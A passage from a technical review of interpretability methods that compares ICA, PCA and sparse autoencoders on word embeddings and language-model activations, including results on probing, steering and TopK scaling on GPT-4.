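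Of the 378 components, 35 concerned sports, 28 concerned numbers and 26 concerned countries, which reflects the corpus. Some were very narrow, such as one that grouped the surnames of famous people called David.

One annotator's judgment is weak evidence, since people can see patterns in random lists, but two other properties correlated with the annotator's judgment. The meaningful components generally reappeared when Musil and Mareček reran ICA from a different random start, and most of the others did not. In the meaningful components, the words with the strongest values also lay mostly at one end, with the rest of the vocabulary near zero. The other components had few words with strong values, and these were scattered over both ends. A reader can therefore discard many noise axes without judging their words.

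In a later version of the work, *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2024), Musil and Mareček ran a word intrusion test on both ends of every axis, with 1,024 questions for each kind of vector. Three people and two language models answered the questions, though one of the models, GPT-4, was used on a more limited scale. The table shows the share of intruders found.

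| Judge | word2vec | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

The human scores look low because most components have a meaning at one end only. Even if people always found the intruder at the 408 ends that the annotator had labeled and guessed at the rest, they would score only 52%. After a correction for the 20% chance of guessing right, people recognized the intruder at about 27% of the ICA ends and 14% of the word2vec ends. All three people chose the correct word for 19% of the ICA questions and 9% of the word2vec questions.

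In the automated test, GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers. They also drew the four related words at random from the top 20 instead of taking the top four. The automated scores are therefore not quite comparable with the human ones, but ICA axes were more readable than the original axes in both tests.

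Two components can also be combined by multiplying a word's values on them, after flipping each component so that its meaningful end is positive. The product is high only if both values are large. In vectors trained on fiction, one component had rumble, roar and murmur at the top and another had cats, predators and lions. The words with the highest products were growl, barking and purr. In the news vectors, the top word for football times Sweden was Ibrahimovic. But some words will always score highest, even if no word has both properties, and Formula 1 times China gave melamine, Vettel, Lap and Xian.

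### ICA against PCA and varimax

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a small English corpus, whitened them, and compared several rotations of the whitened vectors. The baseline, ZCA, whitens the vectors while keeping them as close as possible to the originals.

The table gives the distance ratio that Park and colleagues also used, where a higher value means more coherent top words. It also gives the share of analogies with the right answer among the top ten candidates and the correlation with human similarity ratings, both computed using only each word's ten largest coordinates.

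| Axes | Distance ratio | Analogies, 10 coordinates | Similarity, 10 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

With all 300 coordinates, every method scores 0.54 on analogies and 0.45 on similarity, because rotations preserve distances. The differences in the table therefore come only from the choice of axes. ICA concentrates a word's meaning in fewer coordinates than the other methods, though scores still drop considerably when only ten are kept.

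The gap between ICA and varimax is surprising, because both search the same set of rotations for heavy-tailed axes. One possible reason is that varimax uses fourth powers, which a few extreme words can dominate, while ICA's log cosh grows slowly. The varimax search may also have stopped before reaching the best rotation, since FastICA improved from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

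Whitening also put varimax at a disadvantage. Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the ten-coordinate tests using only the rotations, which preserve the original distances. ICA still led, but by less, scoring 0.41 on analogies and 0.39 on similarity, against 0.29 and 0.34 for the best method of the varimax family. Whitening also lowered the analogy score of the full ICA vectors from 0.62 to 0.54. One can avoid this loss by using whitening only to find the rotation and then applying that rotation to the unwhitened vectors, but this leaves the new coordinates correlated.

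Neither Yamagiwa and colleagues nor Musil and Mareček compared ICA with sparse coding or SPINE on the same vectors. The published intrusion scores can't replace that comparison, because SPINE's 68% and 75% come from axes with only one end to interpret, while Musil and Mareček averaged over both ends. If the answers for one end of every ICA axis had been random guesses, the other end would have scored about 63%. Even that figure isn't directly comparable with SPINE's scores, because the vocabularies and the ways of counting answers also differed.

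### Matching axes across languages, models and images

Independent components should reappear in separately trained models if they reflect properties of the world rather than accidents of training. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on fastText vectors for 50,000 words each in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They ran ICA on each language separately, so no language could influence another's axes.

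They then matched the axes between languages. For English and Spanish, they computed the correlation between every English axis and every Spanish axis across 11,965 translation pairs. They matched the two axes with the highest correlation, set them aside, and repeated this until every axis was matched. Some of the best-matched axes across the seven languages concerned first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants, and meals.

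This procedure gives every axis a partner, even if the match is poor, so the number of matches is not evidence that the axes correspond. The correlations are better evidence because, for ICA, they were clearly high between partners and close to zero between most other pairs of axes. PCA axes matched the same way showed a much weaker pattern.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' translation test supports a weaker claim than their description of the axes as nearly universal. They matched English axes with those of five European languages, then translated each English test word by finding the nearest vector in the other language. The table shows the average share of correct translations. The two fitted methods learn a map between the languages from known translations. For the last column, they first applied a different random linear distortion to each language's vectors.

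| Method | Original vectors | Distorted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Fitted rotation | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA with matched axes | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA with matched axes | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA does far better than PCA, and distortion hardly affects it because whitening undoes most of the stretching. The languages must therefore share some of their non-Gaussian structure. But four out of five translations are wrong, and a simple fitted map shows that the vectors share much more than the matched axes capture.

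Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) applied a stricter test in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They ran ICA ten times on fastText vectors for each of three languages and grouped similar components from different runs into 300 clusters. Only 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese passed their stability threshold. They then took the 118 most stable components from each language and tested which ones corresponded across languages. Forty-seven groups spanned at least two languages, and 26 of them spanned all three, with themes such as fishing, religion, film and war.

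Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Li and colleagues interpret a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36 as fair agreement between the axes and human judgment, but kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other. The evidence supports a common core of axes more than a universal set.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared fastText with BERT, a language model that gives the same word a different vector in each context. The BERT axis that matched "ships and the sea" had high values for "shore" when it meant the coast and a value near zero when it was part of the verb "shore up". Musil and Mareček had found much less meaning in BERT, where many of their components grouped word fragments that began or ended with the same letter, or words that shared a fragment. This may be because Musil and Mareček averaged each fragment's vectors over all its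 contexts, while Yamagiwa and colleagues used 100,000 separate occurrences from running text. Averaging removes the effect of context and gives rare fragments as much weight as common words.

For images, Yamagiwa and colleagues matched the axes of five image models by their values on the same 100,000 photographs, drawn from 1,000 categories. They then used the category names to link one of the models to fastText. One shared axis had high values for pictures of beer and bottles and for the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine". The image model linked to fastText had learned from captions as well as images, which could have produced the match with words. But its axes also aligned well with those of other image models, so captions are probably not the whole explanation.

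### Cosine similarity as a sum over axes

The cosine between two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates. When the axes are interpretable, each product shows how much one property contributes to the similarity. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) applies this decomposition to GloVe vectors after transforming them with ICA and rescaling each word's vector to length 1.

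The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485. On an ICA axis about the spectrum, the two words have the values 0.535 and 0.554, whose product is 0.296, or 61% of the cosine. The next largest contribution is 0.03, from a chemistry axis. PCA gives the same cosine but spreads it over many axes with small products. The pattern held more widely, and ICA did better than PCA on both similarity and analogy tasks when Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the largest products for each pair of words.

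They decide which values deserve attention by comparing each coordinate with a Gaussian of variance 1/300 and correcting for having 300 axes. At the 5% level, the cutoff is about 0.21. "Ultraviolet" exceeds the cutoff on the axes for spectrum, chemistry and space. "Light" exceeds it on the axes for spectrum, function words and boxing, the last presumably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. ICA chooses axes along which the data are far from Gaussian, so the cutoff is more useful as a rule for picking axes than as a literal probability. The cosines are computed from the centred and whitened vectors, so they can differ from those of the original embedding.

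### Recent text embeddings

Recent work has extended ICA from word embeddings to embeddings of whole texts and to activations inside language models, as in *ICA Lens* (2026). Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) used ICA to compare 25 current text-embedding models in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*. They chose ICA over sparse autoencoders partly because their experiments required fitting many models, which takes much less compute with ICA.

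One study took pairs of related texts, such as English sentences and their French translations, fitted 32 components to both sides together, and measured how much the two texts in each pair differed on each component. In a model that does well on English–French translation pairs, most of the difference was on one component, which suggests that the model represents language along a single direction. In a model with a lower score, the difference was not concentrated on one component.

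Models with a more concentrated difference often had better benchmark scores, but not reliably. The rank correlation was 0.81 for matching science questions to answers, 0.76 for German question–answer pairs, 0.29 for Bulgarian ones and 0.18 for summaries. A simpler measure that doesn't use ICA, the overlap between the nearest neighbours of the two texts, had correlations of 0.89, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.64 on the same tasks.

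The number of components had to be small because with many more, FastICA produced no clear peaks or failed to converge. Myntti and colleagues attribute this to the small size and uniformity of the datasets, which had between 80 and 5,000 pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words is a much larger sample for estimating a rotation.

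## L1 sparse autoencoders on a small language model

If a language model stores more features than it has dimensions, neither ICA nor any other rotation can give each feature its own axis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) therefore trained sparse autoencoders on a model's activations and compared their latents (hidden units) with ICA components, principal components and the original axes. The conference version lists the authors in a different order, so some later papers cite it as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

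### The autoencoder

Most of the experiments used Pythia-70M, a transformer with six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on text from the Pile, a large public corpus, and saved its activation vectors for each token (a word or piece of a word). They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

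c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of M are the atoms, each scaled to length 1. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, the same kind of L1 objective as in sparse coding of word vectors. The network learns a separate threshold for each latent through the bias b, rather than applying one fixed threshold to all of them. In practice b is always negative, so a latent stays at zero unless the activation's component along its atom exceeds the threshold.

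The encoder and decoder share the matrix M because the same direction should both detect a feature and represent it. Sharing also halves the memory needed. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it worked less well on the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons inside a transformer), where many latents never became active.

Dictionary sizes ranged from half to eight times the number of dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 latents for the residual stream. The main comparison used 1,024 latents and α = 0.00086. Raising α made the codes sparser and the reconstructions worse, and the tradeoff curve had no sudden bend that would suggest a natural setting. Cunningham and colleagues take the lack of a bend as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one.

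### Scores against neurons, PCA and ICA

The automated interpretability score followed a procedure from OpenAI. The researchers measured each latent's activity on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens and took the 20 fragments where it was strongest. GPT-4 wrote a description of the latent based on five of these, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activity, token by token, on five other strong fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

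These are the first five latents in the dictionary for layer 1, in their arbitrary order:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

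Their average is 0.31, so even the better descriptions predict activity only roughly, and one is worse than useless.

Cunningham and colleagues scored the interpretability of 150 latents in each layer, along with 150 each of the residual stream's original axes, random directions, principal components and independent components (ICA). The paper shows the averages only in a chart. In the early layers, the latents scored far above every alternative, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents were barely ahead. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and the original axes were no more interpretable than random directions.

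The lead may shrink because the autoencoders work less well in later layers, or because of how the test works. Latents in later layers can represent more complex properties, and some are easier to describe by their effect on the next word than by the text that activates them, but the test gave GPT-4 only that text.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. High scores alone are therefore not evidence of superposition.

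### Directions without the bias

The bias could give latents an unfair advantage over principal components. A principal component is active for all vectors on one side of the origin, about half of the total, while a latent with a negative bias stays at zero for weak matches. Removing weak activity might make any direction look easier to interpret.

In preliminary experiments on an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the same group removed the bias and scored the directions alone. On the usual mixture of strongly activating and random fragments, these directions still scored well above neurons and random directions. On random fragments alone, their descriptions became almost useless for predicting activity, presumably because weak interference from other features now counted as activity. Giving random directions a similar negative bias barely raised their scores. These results suggest that the learned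 directions and the bias both matter.

In a related check, the published paper kept only the most active PCA and ICA components for each input, as many as the autoencoder had active latents on average. This closed only a small part of the gap.

### What the score rewards

The latent is strongly active on half of the test fragments, so the score favors latents whose top examples look alike. A description can score well by distinguishing these fragments from random ones, even if it doesn't explain how activation varies within either group.

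Suppose a latent's activation alternates between 6 and 10 in the strong fragments and between 0 and 4 in the random ones. A description that predicts 8 for every token in the strong fragments and 2 for every token in the random ones captures none of the variation within fragments. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is still √(9/13) ≈ 0.83, because the difference between the groups contributes 9 to the variance and the variation within them contributes only 4.

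This problem occurred in the preliminary experiments on the residual stream. Some of the original axes had high activations throughout texts full of numbers, and the description "numeric values" was enough to identify those texts. The original axes scored as well as the latents on the mixed fragments, but when the researchers scored strong and random fragments separately, the latents scored higher on both.

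Testing only random fragments avoids the problem, but ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, which may include no strong example of a rare latent. All the scores in the published paper were lower on this test, but the latents still scored higher than the baselines, especially in the early layers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter baseline than random directions, an autoencoder whose atoms stay random while the rest is trained.

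### Kurtosis and the ICA baseline

Latents with heavier tails scored slightly higher. The correlation between a latent's kurtosis and its score is 0.24 in the paper's text but 0.15 in its table. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that interference from many other features adds up to something roughly Gaussian, so a direction that carries a real feature stands out by its heavy tails. This would also explain why ICA, which searches for non-Gaussian directions, did better than PCA.

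ICA might have done even better with a better implementation. The researchers used FastICA from scikit-learn, a general-purpose library, and ran it on only about 4 million residual stream vectors because it converged slowly. In a discussion of the paper's online announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one of the researchers estimated that this was 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders received. The researcher doubted that more data would help much, since ICA cannot learn an overcomplete dictionary, but did not rule out that it might beat the published baseline.

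*ICA Lens* makes the complaint more strongly. It describes the ICA baseline as an unoptimized CPU program, warns that such programs can fail to converge on many layers of a language model, and offers a more stable way to fit ICA. The comparison therefore shows that sparse autoencoders beat a weak version of ICA in the early layers. A well-fitted ICA might have beaten them at layer 4, where the weak version matched them.

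### Removing and swapping latents

Cunningham and colleagues also changed latents to see how this affected the model's output. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other latents were active on the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The researchers had searched for these examples, so the examples don't show how common such clean latents are.

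A more systematic test used the larger Pythia-410M and sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The researchers replaced "Bob" with another name, recorded the latents, and copied their values into a run on the original sentence. Copying a few latents moved the model's predictions closer to those for the changed sentence than copying the same number of principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The test did not include ICA.

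The autoencoders also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

### Probing with latents

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published parallel work, *Towards Monosemanticity*, which helped make the method widely used. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Other groups soon trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, and by 2025 researchers were asking whether the latents could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't.

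Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders on sparse probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and used published autoencoders for Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activations.

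Latents contain no information that the activations lack, but researchers hoped that a few meaningful latents would make learning easier when data were scarce or noisy. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues tried several methods on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then checked whether including latent-based probes among those methods improved results on new data.

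With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Latents also brought no average gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts, latent-based probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression and often did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC (the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one) of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase.

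The choice of baseline explains some earlier positive results. When the latents and the baselines both used only the last token of each text, the latents outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

Inspecting latents helped the researchers find errors in a standard grammar dataset. Using one latent that was active on ungrammatical text, they found sentences wrongly labeled as correct. Ordinary logistic regression pointed to similar errors, but the latent was more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

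The autoencoders for Gemma use a later design than the L1 version. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs on a smaller model and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that its newer autoencoders beat earlier ones on another probing benchmark but improve only marginally on these 113 tasks.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that latents did worse than simple linear probes, in this case at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompts. Partly for this reason, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and co-authors say that some future form of the method may prove useful even if current ones are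 not.

Probing also tests latents where they are least useful, since the researcher already knows what to look for. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies for *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and they recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when a researcher wants a reusable set of features for discovering things nobody has labeled.

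### Steering with latents

Another possible use is steering, which means changing what a model writes by altering its activations, for example by adding a multiple of one atom. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma models. The 500 concepts for each tested layer came from the published descriptions of latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

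The table also shows how well each method detected the concept in a text, measured by AUC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
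| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the latent with labeled examples instead of its published description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable latent often existed but was not the one chosen by description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain part of the weak results. Still, counting words detected the concepts equally well, and choosing latents that detected concepts better did not improve steering.

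One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that the latents that respond most clearly to a concept in the input rarely make the model write about it. Strengthening a latent that responded to the word "primary" eventually made the model repeat "school", while strengthening one that promoted the word "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Descriptions based only on the texts that activate a latent, like those in Cunningham and colleagues' test, can therefore be right about what activates it but wrong about its effect on the model's output.

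Arad and colleagues turned up each latent on a neutral prompt and kept those that made the expected words more likely. On Gemma-2-9B, the steering score rose from the 0.191 reported by Wu and colleagues to 0.546 in layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 in layer 31. Selection accounts for only part of the gain, because Arad and colleagues already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. The higher averages also exclude concepts whose latents failed the selection, while the scores for competing methods cover all 500 concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 for both layers' concepts.

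In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled latents using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. For several of the sites, steering came close to the published LoRA score but stayed below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the tags were simpler than the original concepts and made prompting more effective too.

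Choosing the right latent for steering remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most strongly associated with a behavior are often not the best ones for producing it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, report that the positions of neighboring atoms partly predict how strongly a latent must be pushed to have an effect. On Qwen3-8B, one of their models, these positions predicted only whether a latent could steer at all.

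## TopK sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

The L1 autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues had at most a few thousand latents. GPT-4 presumably represents far more concepts, and L1 training gets harder to manage as the dictionary grows. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the L1 penalty with Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping the k largest hidden values, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

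### What L1 does to the values it keeps

L1 shrinks the values it keeps, whereas TopK leaves them unchanged. The table shows how much error the shrinkage adds for the earlier example coefficients (0.9, 0.3, −0.1).

| Rule | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with λ = 0.4 | (0.7, 0.1, 0) | 0.09 |
| L1 with λ = 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.03 |
| TopK with k = 2 | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 0.01 |

The weakest L1 penalty that removes the third coefficient is λ = 0.2, and even that gives three times the error of TopK. L1 also distorts the ratio of the first coefficient to the second, which grows from 3 to 7 when λ = 0.4.

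Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders by freezing the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then recalculating the active values to minimize reconstruction error. The values tended to rise in ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, as expected if the penalty had pushed them too low, but showed no such tendency in TopK autoencoders. The recalculation closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK reconstructs better.

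TopK is also more convenient, because a researcher who wants 32 active latents can set k to 32. A researcher using λ can't tell from its value how many latents will be active, so they have to train several autoencoders and see which comes closest.

### The network and its dead latents

For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

and training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖², with no sparsity penalty. The vector b starts near the center of the data. The encoder and decoder have separate matrices, whereas Makhzani and Frey used one matrix for both. Gao and colleagues rescaled every atom to length 1 after each training step. L1 autoencoders need some such limit on the length of the atoms, as sparse coding did. For TopK it is optional, though it slightly reduced the error.

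Dead latents, which never activate, are a serious problem in large dictionaries. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents were dead in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, but only 12 million remained alive.

Makhzani and Frey had dealt with this by starting with a large k and lowering it. Gao and colleagues instead start each latent with the same direction in the encoder as in the decoder, and add a second loss called AuxK. It works as follows. Training flags a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for about 10 million tokens. For each input, the main reconstruction leaves an error e = x − x̂. The dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, then produce their own reconstruction ê of that error, and the total loss becomes

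‖x − x̂‖² + ‖e − ê‖² / 32

The dead latents thus learn to represent whatever the active ones miss, until some become useful enough to be selected again. This adds about 10% to the training compute. In the autoencoder with 16 million latents, 7%, or more than a million, were still dead at the end of training.

### How the error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-2 small, an old model with public weights, and on a series of models built like GPT-4. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better, in a regular way. For GPT-4, they fitted the share of variance left unexplained with n latents, k of them active, by

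L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

With k = 32, the first term is proportional to n^(−0.16), so doubling the number of latents lowers it by about 11%. With k = 128, the exponent is −0.22 and doubling lowers the term by 14%. Extra latents therefore help more when more of them can be active at once.

The second term doesn't depend on n. For k = 32 it is about 0.20, which would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained however large the dictionary is. The formula describes the sizes tested and can't hold for all sizes, because a dictionary with an atom for every possible direction would reconstruct everything. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of each activation is close to unstructured noise, for which extra atoms help very little. On pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell only as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26)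 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension.

For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder until it stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents took about 4.5 times as many tokens. At the same k, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

### Comparison with ReLU autoencoders

With 32,768 latents, TopK autoencoders reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity, and their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. The ReLU autoencoders generally had no more dead latents than the TopK ones, so dead latents don't explain the difference. TopK's advantage was even larger when Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how well it predicted the next token.

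Better reconstruction doesn't make latents interpretable, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether simple descriptions fit them. The usual automated score relies mostly on the strongest activations and can be high even when a description is too broad. In one earlier case, a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored well. Gao and colleagues therefore sampled examples at random from all the places where a latent was active, including those where it was only weakly active.

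Their descriptions came from Neuron to Graph, a program that needs little compute and writes patterns of tokens. For each example, the program finds the shortest piece of text that still activates the latent, then checks which tokens in it a wildcard can replace. Recall is the share of the latent's activity that the patterns capture, and precision is the share of the patterns' matches on which the latent is active. On GPT-2, recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU autoencoders with the same number of latents and similar sparsity. Precision was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure.

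Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to TopK setting weak activations to zero, since these often don't fit a latent's main theme. The evidence is limited to patterns of tokens, so a latent for a topic or a tone would score poorly even if a person could name it immediately. They acknowledge that many random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, don't fit a single concept.

Latents were easier to describe by token patterns when k was small, but increasing k concentrated the effects of removing a latent on fewer output tokens. This trend ended when k reached 512, close to GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where many latents were active on a large share of all inputs and the code was no longer usefully sparse.

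### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Some latents were active on the same concept in several languages, and others on technical ideas such as rings in algebra. These are selected examples, and Gao and colleagues don't estimate how many of the other latents are as easy to interpret.

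Replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions reduced the quality of its predictions to about that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero, is too lenient. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. On this measure, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss.

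Gao and colleagues also stopped training the autoencoder before it had finished improving because they lacked the computing power to continue, so its results are not the best possible with 16 million latents.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

TopK uses exactly k latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or a rare technical term. Gao and colleagues say this is probably suboptimal and suggest fixing the average number of latents per token instead. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, however those values are distributed among the inputs.

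Suppose k = 2 and two inputs have the hidden values (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.7, 0.6). TopK keeps the two largest values for each input, so it keeps 0.3 and drops 0.6. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which leaves the first input with one active latent and the second with three. After training, a fixed cutoff replaces the batch selection, so the code for an input doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

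The number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. At the same average sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, a method that learns a separate cutoff for each latent, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only when k was 16, the smallest value tested. The experiments did not measure interpretability.

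JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents directly. As Shi and colleagues explain, it needs an approximate gradient to learn its cutoffs, because a tiny change in a cutoff usually leaves the number of active latents the same. Unlike BatchTopK, JumpReLU doesn't let users set that number exactly in advance.

### When k is too small

Both methods still need a target for the average number of active latents. Most comparisons treat this target as a free choice between a sparser code and a better reconstruction, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that it has a correct value, and that an autoencoder trained with a different one learns the wrong atoms.

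A small calculation shows why. Suppose k = 1 and there are two perpendicular features, A and B, each with strength 1 when present. Half the inputs contain only A and half contain both. If the atoms match A and B exactly, the squared error is 0 for inputs with only A and 1 for inputs with both, since only one atom can be used. The average is 0.5. If A's atom is tilted by 10° toward B, the error rises to 0.03 for A alone but falls to 0.66 for both, so the average drops to about 0.34. Minimizing the error therefore tilts the atom, even though it then no longer represents A alone.

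Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this in artificial data. One experiment used 50 features with perpendicular directions and correlated activations, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents recovered all the features. With an average of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same number of active latents. With an average of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

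Features that rarely occur together get mixed too, with a negative sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative Harry Potter component, because the two seldom appear in the same text. This could be one reason steering with latents often works less well than hoped, since adding such a latent's direction to an activation changes several unrelated features at once.

If these results carry over to language models, a plot of error against sparsity can't show which autoencoder has the right atoms, because the correct dictionary would look worse than a mixed one whenever k is too small. This weakens the evidence about features from Gao and colleagues' reconstruction results and from the earlier comparison of a rotation with BatchTopK on image embeddings.

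Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. It is higher when atoms mix the same features, because they then point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, it was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active on average, and sparse probing performance peaked at about the same number. Many published autoencoders have fewer than 100 active latents.

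The figure of 200 is approximate. For one of the models, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. A list of 200 active concepts per token is also long for a person to read. In the artificial data, training still found the right features when k started too high and was lowered, but not when it started too low and was raised. This also supports Makhzani and Frey's practice of starting with a large k.

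### Splitting and absorption

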